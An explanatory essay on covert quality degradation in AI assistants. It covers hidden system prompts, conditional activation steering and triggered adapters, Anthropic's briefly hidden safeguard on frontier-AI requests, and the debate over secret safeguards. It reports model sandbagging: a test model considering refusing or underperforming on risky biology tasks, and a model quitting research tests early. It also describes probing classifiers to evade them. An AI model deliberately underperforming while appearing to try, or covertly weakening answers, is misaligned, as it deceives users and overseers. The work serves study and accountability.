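# Detecting and disclosing covert quality degradation in deployed AI assistants

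## What covert degradation is and how an answer can be weakened

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A company, called the provider, operates the assistant on its own servers. The large providers limit the help their assistants give on some subjects, such as computer intrusion and biological weapons. They can do this openly or through covert degradation, in which a provider deliberately lowers the quality of an answer without telling the user. The practice became a public dispute in June 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind Claude, announced such a measure for its model Claude Fable 5 and withdrew it within days. People disagree about whether covert degradation is ever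 justified and whether anyone outside the provider could detect it.

Suppose an engineer's program for training a language model across several hundred chips keeps stalling, and she asks an assistant to find out why. With full help, the assistant traces the stall to chips that wait on one another for data, and proposes a fix. In an open refusal, the system declines. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* documents such a refusal for software that calls its models directly. The software receives the error code cyber_policy instead of an answer, and customers who think the block is wrong can contact support. In a visible fallback, a weaker model answers and the user is told of the switch. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with Fable 5, describes a fallback in the company's apps, where a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8,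 and a notice names the model that answered.

The remaining possibility is that she gets a fluent, confident answer labeled with the name of the model she chose. The text gives no sign that the answer was restricted, and it leads her to inspect the wrong component.

Three conditions define that last case: the provider acts deliberately, the answer is worse than it would otherwise have been, and nobody tells the user.

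The natural baseline for judging whether an answer has been made worse is the answer the same service would have given without the intervention. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, formalise this kind of comparison for a different abuse, in which a provider that charges by the token secretly makes its model long-winded. They write Y₀ for the response of the untouched service and Yₐ for the response after the intervention, and they count the intervention as an attack if it raises the expected length. Replacing length with a measure of quality, q, gives E[q(Yₐ)] < E[q(Y₀)] as the condition for degradation. The condition compares expected quality because a weakened service will still produce some good answers. The padding attacks mostly fall outside this definition, because they made answers more than ten times longer but lowered accuracy by only 1.88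 percentage points on average.

Disclosure to users can be more or less specific. A general notice is a statement in a published document that some answers may be restricted. A per-answer notice tells the user that a particular answer was restricted, and why. Anthropic gave only a general notice of its first measure for Fable 5. The programmer Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording: "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". The measure meets the definition of covert degradation because users had no way to know when an answer had been weakened.

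### The path of a request

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) starts by distinguishing the model from the deployed system. The engineer's input passes through several other programs before it reaches the model, and the model's output passes through more before it reaches her screen.

Her request first meets a safety classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and flags those in a restricted category. Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of frontier AI. Earlier requests can also affect screening. OpenAI explains on a help page that after a run of risky-looking requests, every later request from the same account can go through extra checks for a time, whatever its subject. A classifier can also flag a harmless request as restricted, which is called a false positive, and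 the user is then exposed to whatever the provider does with flagged requests.

A router then chooses which model will answer. Other software combines the engineer's words, the earlier conversation, and the system prompt into the text the model will read. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the provider that users normally do not see. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the system picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. An output filter may then inspect the answer and withhold it, as when OpenAI's users see "This content can't be shown".

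The classifier can identify requests about a particular subject, but it doesn't weaken the answers itself. For topic-conditional degradation (degradation applied only to those requests), a provider must pair the classifier with a method that acts at a later stage. Almost any later stage would work, including the output filter, which could delete a crucial step and pass on the rest.

Some users also reach the model through a gateway, a service run by another company that forwards requests to several providers. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) examines what such services lose or change along the way. One gateway it tested responded to errors by sending requests to a different provider while still returning the ordinary success code, so a user could blame the wrong company for a bad answer.

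### Methods of weakening an answer

The original Fable 5 text listed three methods: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. All three are serving-time interventions, which change a model's behaviour while it answers without altering the trained model.

Prompt modification is the simplest method. The provider adds an instruction to the hidden system prompt, for example to stay with generalities, or rewrites the user's request before the model processes it. Chen and colleagues raised billable output more than thirteenfold with a single hidden instruction. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to its coding tool's system prompt to curb wordiness, and later found that the line lowered performance on one evaluation by 3%, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A provider may fail to keep such an instruction secret because it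 exists as text, and users sometimes coax a model into revealing it.

A steering vector leaves no such text. As a model works, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations or the hidden state, that represents what the model has computed so far. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, describe how to find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to refusing. They combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant replies, recorded the activations for the resulting 10,000 contrasting pairs, and extracted the main direction of variation. While the model answers, software adds that direction to the hidden state:

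h′ = h + α·v

Here h is the hidden state, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. Steering has little effect if α is too small, and the text loses coherence if α is too large.

Applied this way, the vector affects every request. Lee and colleagues added a switch. They extracted another vector, c, from prompts on a chosen subject, and let it decide when the push applies:

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h))·α·v

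The term proj_c h is the part of the hidden state that lies along c, and sim measures how closely the two directions agree. The function f equals 1 when the agreement passes a set threshold and 0 otherwise. The vector v is therefore added only on the chosen subject, and the model's own activations serve as the classifier. In the experiments, the model refused openly rather than giving poor answers. But the formula doesn't restrict what v represents, so a direction associated with shallow or careless work could be used instead if someone found a good one. Later methods surveyed in *GAPS* (2026) scale the added vector by the output of a trained detector, which would allow the degradation to vary in strength.

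Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a model. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is cheaper and trains only a small add-on, called an adapter. LoRA, a widely used form, freezes the weights W and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, so that the model runs with W + BA (*DeltaServe*, 2026). *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) puts a typical adapter at about 1% of the model's size and describes servers that store many adapters and fetch them on demand. Requests with different adapters can share one pass through the frozen model, so a provider could attach an adapter to the engineer's request and leave it off the next one in the queue. Chen and colleagues trained a padding adapter on a mixture of normal and padded answers, and it took effect only when the provider appended a hidden trigger to the request.

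Other methods are ordinary ways to save money and time. A router can pick a smaller model, which is model substitution if the provider still presents the answer as the advertised model's work. Models generally give better results when they reason for longer, so a provider can also weaken an answer by cutting reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers.

A provider can also lower numerical precision. Providers commonly run models with 16-bit numbers, and storing the weights in 8 or 4 bits makes the model cheaper to run but rounds the weights more coarsely. On tasks with long inputs, *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) measured average accuracy losses of 0.8% and 0.2% for two 8-bit methods, and noticeably larger losses at 4 bits. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), the performance of 3-bit and 4-bit versions of several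 models usually changed little on general tasks but fell more on hard competition mathematics, where a small early error can spoil a long chain of steps. This complicates testing for topic-conditional degradation, because a provider that lowered precision for everybody would still hurt some subjects more than others.

### Look-alikes

Many bad answers have nothing to do with a safeguard. Bugs are the clearest example. In March 2026, a faulty update to Anthropic's coding tool kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and the assistant began to seem forgetful to users.

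Changes made to save money or time are harder to classify. The same month, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in that tool from high to medium because long waits made the program appear frozen. It explained the change in a dialog box and reversed it in April. Fortune (2026) reported that some paying users of the company's other products could not change the setting. Anthropic expected a small loss of quality, but that was not its aim. If a provider made such a cut without telling users, they would have good reason to object, and on a broad reading of "deliberately" the provider would be covertly degrading answers, though not by topic.

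A training-time limit is a restriction built into a model before release. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it disclosed that it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity abilities. Like a covert safeguard, such a limit is intentional and targets a particular topic. But if the training worked, the provider has no better answer to withhold, and every user gets the same limited model.

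Sometimes the shortfall comes from the model's own misplaced caution. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives a harmless example, in which Claude 3 Sonnet often replied that it could not draw pictures out of text characters, though it could. The post treats this as a possible case of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability while appearing to try. The Fable 5 system card describes a more serious case, in which a test version of the underlying model, with its safeguards against harmful requests removed, showed some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of risky biology tasks. Anthropic judged the effect on its conclusions insignificant. To an outside observer, though, such behaviour would look much like a covert safeguard, because it depends on the topic and users are not told about it.

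| Cause of the weaker answer | Does the provider intend the loss of quality? | Topic-conditional? | Disclosed to the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert degradation used as a safeguard | Yes | Yes | No, or only in a general notice |
| Visible fallback | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the answer |
| Bug | No | Not by design | Only once the provider has found it |
| Cost or speed saving | Foreseen, not sought | No, though hard subjects may lose more | Sometimes |
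| Training-time limit | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, in a general notice |
| Model's own misplaced caution | No | Often | Rarely |

### Why users rarely notice

The engineer sees only the answer she was given, not the one the untouched service would have produced. She can't get that answer by asking again, because an honest service's answers vary too. Most assistants choose tokens partly at random. Even when software always takes the most probable token, results can differ, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions slightly changes the total. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that this order can depend on how the server has grouped a request with those of other users, so the same prompt sent twice may get different answers.

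The rounding errors are tiny, but they can change which word a model picks when two words have similar probabilities. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on. They also tested one small reasoning model on a set of competition problems across twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points at a common 16-bit precision, and the variation vanished at 32 bits. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the standard deviation at 16 bits was only about 1 point.

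Much of this noise averages out over many questions. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that in identical reruns of four models on 6,596 phrasings of school mathematics questions, between 1.2% and 2.3% of outcomes changed, about equally in both directions. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), small models answered only about 50% to 80% of multiple-choice questions consistently over ten repetitions, yet their overall scores barely changed. An auditor with thousands of questions may therefore be able to detect a decline that a user could not detect from a single answer.

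Suppose a service solves 80% of problems like the engineer's at full strength and 60% when weakened. A wrong answer is then twice as likely from the weakened service (40% against 20%), so a single failure only doubles the odds that hers has been weakened. If she first put the chance at one in a thousand, it is now about two in a thousand.

She first has to recognise the failure. She asked because she did not know why her program was stalling, so she may spend a day on a plausible wrong diagnosis before she doubts it. Providers also have trouble recognising failures, even with far better information. Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish complaints about its coding tool from normal variation in feedback, and its internal tests did not initially reproduce the faults. Deliberate degradation could be even harder to identify. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from Forethought, a research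 group that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that a provider could aim a conditional change at a very small share of users and roll it back quickly.

Even firm evidence that answers had become worse would not establish the cause. Camargo proves this with a construction. Let P(w|x) be the probability that a model produces token w after text x, and let Q(w|x) be any other set of probabilities that uses only tokens that are possible under P. Adding log(Q/P) to the model's internal score for each token makes the service produce text with exactly the probabilities Q. A different model, trained so that its own probabilities are Q, would produce the same text without any intervention. No amount of output can distinguish the two cases, so an investigator needs something more, such as a reference copy of the model or access to the provider's systems. Output alone cannot establish motive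 either, because a bug and a deliberate safeguard can produce the same text.

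## Anthropic's limits on AI research help in 2026

An outsider who sees only an assistant's answers cannot establish why they got worse. In the most fully documented case of covert degradation, Anthropic itself described the measure that caused it, in the system card it published with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026.

That day the company released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, and Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards. Most of these safeguards used the visible fallback to Opus 4.8. They covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, described the launch settings as "deliberately more conservative" (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Some legitimate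 scientific and security work would therefore go to the weaker model too, though Anthropic expected this to become less common as testing continued.

### The hidden safeguard

The card also described a safeguard for requests aimed at developing frontier language models, the most capable of their time. Anthropic's examples included pretraining pipelines (the software that prepares text and feeds it to a model in the first stage of training), infrastructure for training across many chips, and the design of machine learning chips. The engineer whose training program stalls on several hundred chips is asking about training infrastructure, so her request could plausibly have triggered the safeguard.

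Anthropic planned neither a fallback nor a notice for these requests. Fable 5 itself would answer, but a hidden instruction, a steering vector or a small fine-tuned adapter would make the answer less effective. Anthropic said it worried that Claude might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's prediction that there would be "minimal behavioral impact" apart from Claude being less effective at frontier development, and that Claude would "still respond helpfully". That assurance is hard to reconcile with the safeguard's purpose, which was to make some answers less useful.

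Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the text that Willison reproduces. The rate within the affected organisations could be much higher. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all the weakened answers, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of the traffic, the share would have been 3%. Either rate could matter a great deal to a team that relied on the model every day.

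Anthropic's published data suggest that the visible safeguards were triggered more often. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data in which fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.03%, because a session can contain many requests.

### Discovery and reversal

On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a user quoted the passage 52 minutes after a link to Anthropic's card appeared. Willison credited another blogger, Jonathon Ready, with drawing attention to it, and believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

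Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes a backlash that began within hours and included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, objected that the limits would hold back AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

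The critics differed on the remedy. In his Interconnects post, Lambert found the visible cybersecurity and biology filters oversensitive and frustrating but thought Anthropic was entitled to impose them. He considered the hidden safeguard the damaging part. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of restrictions.

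Goldman's article, dated 10 June, reports that Anthropic had decided to make the safeguard visible. The hidden version had lasted about two days. The company apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". In an announcement to developers, which Willison reproduces, it promised that from that week Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests and users would see each time this happened. Third-party software that calls the model through its programming interface (API) would receive a reason for each refusal.

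Anthropic had chosen secrecy partly because it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner. With the change, it warned of more false positives while it refined the classifiers. More people with harmless requests might get the weaker model, but they would know, and could rephrase the question or take it elsewhere. The original design would have caught fewer harmless requests, but the people affected would have had no reason to doubt the answers they got.

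### What changed in the system card

Anthropic issued a revised card on 11 June. In the changelog, it acknowledges that an earlier version described different safeguards and lists the passages it rewrote. The examples of restricted work stayed the same. The section on new safeguards no longer includes the three methods or the two estimates of how many requests and organisations would be affected. Anthropic now says there that the classifiers should not affect most AI development and research. The original figures are available only in old copies of the card or in quotations.

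The rewritten section gives more detail about what happens after a classifier flags an API request. The API blocks the request by default, but developers can choose an automatic fallback, which the response then records. Anthropic also concedes in this section that it prioritized robustness and coverage over precision to launch sooner.

Anthropic also edited a section on the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other well-resourced AI developers. It deleted a footnote about the alignment of models running the hidden safeguard, saying the footnote was no longer relevant. The subject was awkward for a risk assessment because the safeguard made Claude do worse work for some of the same developers on Anthropic's own instructions.

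Anthropic kept some information about the hidden version in a section on model welfare, which considers whether the model might have interests that deserve protection. Early prototypes of the safeguard had caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, accompanied by what Anthropic called "apparent distress". It compared the behaviour to "answer thrashing", a pattern it had documented in an earlier model. During development, it therefore tracked outward signs of distress and the output of probes, detectors that read a model's internal activations. The version it launched produced no more apparent distress than the unrestricted model.

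Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic reports resolving the central ones by launch. The model preferred the visible replacement but still had some objections. It is unclear how much weight such stated preferences deserve, but the reasoning failures suggest that a crude intervention can disrupt a model's work in ways that an observer who can read its reasoning might notice. Anthropic had evidently removed the most obvious symptoms before release.

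### The missing measurements

The welfare section compares apparent distress with and without the safeguard, but not the quality of answers. The original passage also gave no figure for how much quality was lost. A user who asked Fable 5 about training infrastructure on 9 June therefore cannot tell whether a weakened answer would have been slightly vague or seriously wrong.

Users can estimate how much a visible fallback reduces performance much more easily, because they can look up the replacement model's results. On the Diamond subset of FrontierCode, a set of software engineering tasks, Fable 5 passed 30.2% and Opus 4.8 passed 14.5%, so a fallback could halve the chance of success on work of that difficulty. The card also reports the effect of fallbacks during Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test made up of tasks at a computer's command line. A safeguard switched 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts to Opus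 4.8 partway through. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for the less restricted Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also published evidence that the visible cybersecurity safeguards worked. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 succeeded at none of the offensive tasks in cybersecurity tests, and that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards in general. Neither the original nor the revised account of the AI-development safeguard includes comparable evidence that the hidden version slowed anyone down.

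Other gaps make it hard to reconstruct what users experienced. Anthropic introduced its three methods with "such as", so the passage does not show which of them it used or whether it combined them. It said that hidden safeguards produced "very few false positives" but gave no rate. It promised notices only for future requests, and its announcement of the reversal gave customers no way to check whether Fable 5 had weakened any of the answers they had already received.

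### The training-time limit in Fable 5.2

Anthropic handled its next restriction of this kind differently, by disclosing it at launch. It announced the upgraded models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and disclosed that it had limited some of their abilities during training. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the relevant passages.

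The limit covers the research skills that Anthropic thought could most directly accelerate AI development. The two areas it named were improving the architecture of large language models and optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. Anthropic said that in such areas both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 perform "at about the level of Opus 5.5", another of its models. It said that the training changes had not affected agentic coding (in which the model carries out long programming tasks by itself), hardware development or traditional machine-learning research, including interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

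Anthropic also said that it does not alter these capabilities while the model is answering. For a few AI development topics, such as writing kernels for certain unusual chips, it kept a visible fallback, this time to the model Opus 5.

Besides being disclosed differently, the training-time limit differs from the June safeguard in that it applies to everyone, including the vetted organisations that use Mythos 5.2. A classifier's mistake therefore can't expose an individual user to it. But Anthropic also can't lift it for a customer with a good reason, though it can lift the cybersecurity and biology safeguards for one.

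The disclosure is a general notice. A notice on each answer would be difficult to provide, because the system would have to recognise when a differently trained model would have done better. Users therefore have to judge whether their work falls inside the limited area, and the boundary is unclear in places. For example, a researcher testing a small change to a language model might reasonably call it traditional machine-learning research, but the same change could count as improving an architecture.

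The scores below, from Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, give a rough sense of how much the limit might reduce performance.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Agentic coding | 49.1% | 45.5% | 32.4% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Agentic coding | 69.9% | 62.3% | 56.3% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research | 74.6% | 58.7% | 52.6% |
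| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Reasoning across many subjects | 74.2% | 67.7% | 65.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | Knowledge work | 41.3% | 21.3% | 17.9% |

None of these benchmarks isolates kernel optimisation or architecture research, so they can't confirm the stated level. Across them, Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by anywhere from 3.6 percentage points on FrontierCode to 20 on the Remote Labor Index, and that lead should shrink to about zero in the areas where Anthropic limits help. Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 on all five tests, so somebody who moved from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 might still see no decline in those areas. They would miss an improvement instead, which is harder to notice than a decline.

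A customer could also miss the announcement. On the product page, Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 for machine-learning research loops in which the model repeatedly tries a change, measures the result and improves on it. The page's section on safeguards covers cybersecurity and biology. The recommendation is consistent with Anthropic's claim that it did not limit traditional machine-learning research, but someone choosing a model for AI development would also need to read the launch post to learn about the limits.

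Outside evidence is limited so far. Breunig points to a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 scored below GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. That result would be expected if Fable 5.2, generally the stronger model, had a real weakness in this area. It doesn't show when Anthropic introduced the weakness, and Camargo's argument implies that more tests of the same kind wouldn't either. Unless somebody inspects Anthropic's systems, the only evidence that it changes nothing at serving time is its own statement.

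After June, many people were reluctant to take Anthropic's word. In late November, some users accused Claude of silently sabotaging their machine-learning projects, which Anthropic denied and Breunig considered unsubstantiated. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, wrote that, according to the Fable 5.2 system card, Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. Even if that figure is accurate, it would not by itself show that the training-time limit was responsible, and Kowalski lists early quitting as a separate possible cause of failed work. A model might stop because it lacks a skill, misjudges the task, or has learned to give up too soon. Running the same tests on Opus 5.5 would be a useful first check. If Opus 5.5 rarely quit, the limit as Anthropic described it could not fully explain the result, since the two models are supposed to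 be about equally capable in the restricted areas.

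## The case for hiding some safeguards from users

Anthropic apologised for hiding its Fable 5 safeguard, but it called the decision a wrong tradeoff, which implied that secrecy had some benefit. A provider that tells its users about a restriction also tells the people trying to get past it. Email operators, payment companies and social networks have the same problem and also keep some things secret.

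### Anthropic's reasons

In the statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic reasoned that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Probing means sending many requests and learning from the responses which ones the safeguard catches. Mowshowitz compares a notice on every restricted answer to an oracle, because anyone can use it to check whether a given request is restricted. With enough checks, a determined person can reword a forbidden request until it passes. The provider can broaden the safeguard to catch the rewordings, but then it also catches more harmless requests.

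Without notices, users have a harder time working out what triggers a safeguard, and the provider can limit it to the requests that worry it. The provider can also release the model sooner, because it doesn't first have to build a filter that withstands constant probing. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's decision was badly wrong, but he grants that it was the best option for users that met the company's requirements, judged only by the answers they received. He also thinks many critics compared the decision with the wrong alternative. Anthropic was never going to give the public an unrestricted Fable 5, so the practical alternative was to use the older Opus model for every request.

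Anthropic's remaining reason was that some people would ignore its terms, which forbid customers to build competing models with Claude. In the original wording, which Interconnects quotes at length, the company wrote that enforcement through safeguards avoids accelerating "the actors most willing to violate these terms". According to Mowshowitz, it later clarified that it mainly had foreign adversaries in mind, and banning individual accounts does little against them. Such a group would learn from an open refusal that the provider had noticed a particular request, and could quickly open another account or take the work elsewhere. A quietly weakened answer gives no such warning and may also waste the group's time.

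The point about warning violators goes beyond what Anthropic wrote. In the revised system card, Anthropic described a visible fallback but kept the sentence about violators almost word for word. That sentence supports enforcing the terms with software, but it supports secrecy only if notices help people evade the software.

### Four premises

Put as an argument, the case for hiding a safeguard runs as follows:

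1. Full help with the restricted requests could contribute to grave harm.
2. A visible signal makes the safeguard much easier to evade.
3. The safeguard rarely flags an innocent request.
4. An innocent person who gets a weakened answer loses little.

If all of this is true, a provider that always notifies users about its safeguards gives up real protection to spare a few people a small inconvenience. This is a serious argument, and someone who respects users could make it.

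### How grave the harm is

Anthropic's original reason for the safeguard was the risk of speeding up AI development, though it described itself as "uncertain about the severity" of such risks. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a statement in which the company added a national security reason. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries optimise their own chips.

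The company also had a commercial interest in hindering competitors, which Mowshowitz considers legitimate. But a company is a poor judge of how grave a harm is when preventing it also protects its sales. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested a test of the safety rationale in a post that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes. He argued that if the aim is to slow AI that improves itself, the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. The frontier would then stay where it was. This wouldn't address the national security concern, but it shows that restricting outsiders is only one way to slow the field, and the one that burdens the leading company least.

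A developer may choose a visible safeguard even when the potential harm is very grave. In the same system card, Anthropic treats the underlying model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It still chose a visible fallback for biology, plausibly because it could tolerate a crude filter there. Mowshowitz describes the range of biology questions that trigger it as sometimes comically broad. An equally crude filter around machine learning would have annoyed a great many programmers. If this explanation is right, Anthropic hid the AI development safeguard so it could keep the filter narrow and avoid that disruption.

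### What a notice gives away

Notices help people who want to evade a safeguard. It is harder to tell how much protection the provider gains by removing the notices, because an adversary can still check the quality of the answers.

Consider again a service that solves 80% of some set of problems at full strength and 60% when weakened. With a notice, a user learns of the weakening in one request. Without one, a user who starts at even odds and grades the answers needs between 40 and 50 of them, on average, to become 99% sure that the service is weakened. Secrecy therefore makes each probe take tens of times as many requests, which will put off a casual violator. But if the weakened service solves only 20% of the problems, about seven answers are enough, so a provider that makes the degradation more severe also makes it easier to notice.

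A rival laboratory has the resources to grade 50 answers. Its staff know what good advice looks like, and they can run the suggested code and measure whether training got faster. A lone programmer usually has neither the expertise nor the time. Secrecy therefore protects best against the people who pose the least danger, which is a weakness in a measure aimed mainly at foreign adversaries.

Computer security experts have long disagreed about this kind of protection. The IETF, which sets the internet's technical rules, describes one instance in *SMTP* (2025), a draft revision of the email standard. Mail servers can announce which software and version they run, which helps administrators trace faults but may also help an attacker. Those who favour the announcement argue that securing the server is far better than hoping that hiding these details will protect it. The IETF leaves the choice to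 each site but wants the software to be able to give the information.

On that reasoning, secrecy is easiest to defend when it is temporary and gives the provider time to fix a weakness. Anthropic's plan to ship early and improve later partly fits that description, but in the original passage Anthropic promised only to make its detection more precise and gave no date for making the safeguard visible.

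The time saved was also small. On launch day, Nathan Lambert asked in his Interconnects post why Anthropic did not use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did for other subjects. Within two days, the company promised to do so. It could reuse its existing fallback, and it accepted more false positives instead of delaying the model. This mostly defeats the argument from speed, though not the argument for narrow targeting.

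### How many flagged requests are innocent

"Very few false positives" can mean either that the classifier flags a small share of innocent requests or that a small share of the requests it flags are innocent. A safeguard can easily meet the first standard and still fail the second.

Suppose that 0.02% of requests are true targets, that the classifier catches 90% of those, and that it wrongly flags 0.01% of innocent requests. These inputs are invented. In a million requests they give:

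| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True targets | 200 | 180 |
| Innocent requests | 999,800 | about 100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 280 |

Of the 280 flagged requests, 100 (about 36%) are innocent. The share is this high even though the classifier flags only one innocent request in 10,000, because innocent requests outnumber true targets by about 5,000 to one. If true targets were ten times rarer, the innocent share would rise to about 85%. To reduce it to roughly 5% with the original number of targets, the classifier could flag no more than one innocent request in 100,000.

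The example flags 0.028% of all requests, close to the 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard to affect. It shows that a safeguard can affect a tiny share of traffic and still be wrong in a large share of those cases. The 36% figure is not an estimate for Fable 5, because Anthropic never published the error rate.

The mistakes of a classifier for AI development would also be concentrated among people whose work resembles AI development. Ready, the blogger who drew attention to the hidden safeguard, runs a small travel app and trains its search models himself. He points out that start-ups now routinely use techniques that were once confined to AI laboratories. A developer like him might trigger the classifier repeatedly on the same project, so the 100 innocent requests in the example could come from ten people who each get ten bad answers.

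If a provider doesn't tell wrongly flagged users about a safeguard, they have no reason to complain, and the provider loses its best source of corrections. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it asked users to report mistaken flags through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form, and said the reports would help it tune the classifiers. Staff can read a sample of flagged requests without such reports, but the text alone may not show whether an engineer works for a rival laboratory or a hospital. Hiding the safeguard therefore makes it harder to check the error rate that is supposed to justify hiding it.

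A Dutch case described by Leerssen (2024) in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* illustrates how long a hidden mistake can last. In autumn 2023, Danny Mekić, a legal academic with more than 20,000 followers on the social network X, criticised a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material. X's automated system reacted to his posts by restricting his account, and X did not tell him. He found out because other users had trouble finding him in the search box. He sent several emails and after a month received a general description of X's policy that neither confirmed nor denied a restriction. Only in January 2024 did X's lawyers admit that the company had restricted his account and later lifted the restriction. Mekić had unusual legal skill and an audience that noticed his absence, whereas someone who gets a poor answer from an AI assistant has no audience to alert them.

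### What a weakened answer costs

Defenders of hidden safeguards can accept all these numbers and still argue that visible safeguards are worse because they flag more innocent people. Whether this argument is right depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Suppose a hidden safeguard flags n₁ innocent requests, each time doing the user harm c₁, and a visible one flags n₂, each time doing harm c₂. Hiding the safeguard is better for innocent users as a group when n₁c₁ < n₂c₂. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that making the safeguard visible forces the provider to flag 1,000 innocent requests per million instead of 100. Hiding it is then better if a hidden mistake does less than ten times as much harm as a visible one.

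The engineer whose training program keeps stalling might lose ten minutes to a visible fallback while she asks another assistant. If a hidden safeguard sends her to the wrong component for an eight-hour day, she loses 48 times as much. At those rates, a thousand visible mistakes would waste about 167 hours, and a hundred hidden ones 800 hours. But if the hidden answer is merely vague and she loses 20 minutes, a hundred hidden mistakes would waste only about 33 hours, so hiding the safeguard would waste much less time than showing it.

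So the argument depends on the degradation being mild. But the engineer and the rival laboratory get the same treatment, so an answer that barely hinders her will not delay the rival for long.

The best reply in defense of hidden safeguards is that small losses accumulate. A laboratory that depends on thousands of answers might lose months if each is slightly weakened, while a person whom the classifier mistakenly flags once loses a few minutes. This argument works for isolated mistakes, but not for someone like Ready, whose ordinary work keeps resembling the restricted kind.

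The sum also leaves out people whom the classifier never flags but who start to doubt the answers they get. Mowshowitz thinks this harm is decisive, and that visible restrictions on ten times as many requests would have been less disruptive.

### Fraud filters, spam and hidden posts

Card payments are a familiar example of a secret safeguard. The payments company Stripe gives merchants a code that explains why a payment failed. When the code indicates that Stripe suspects fraud or that the card is stolen, Stripe instructs the merchant to withhold the details and present the failure as a generic decline. This makes it harder for a thief to learn why the card was declined. But both thieves and honest customers know that the payment failed, so an honest customer can call the bank or use another card.

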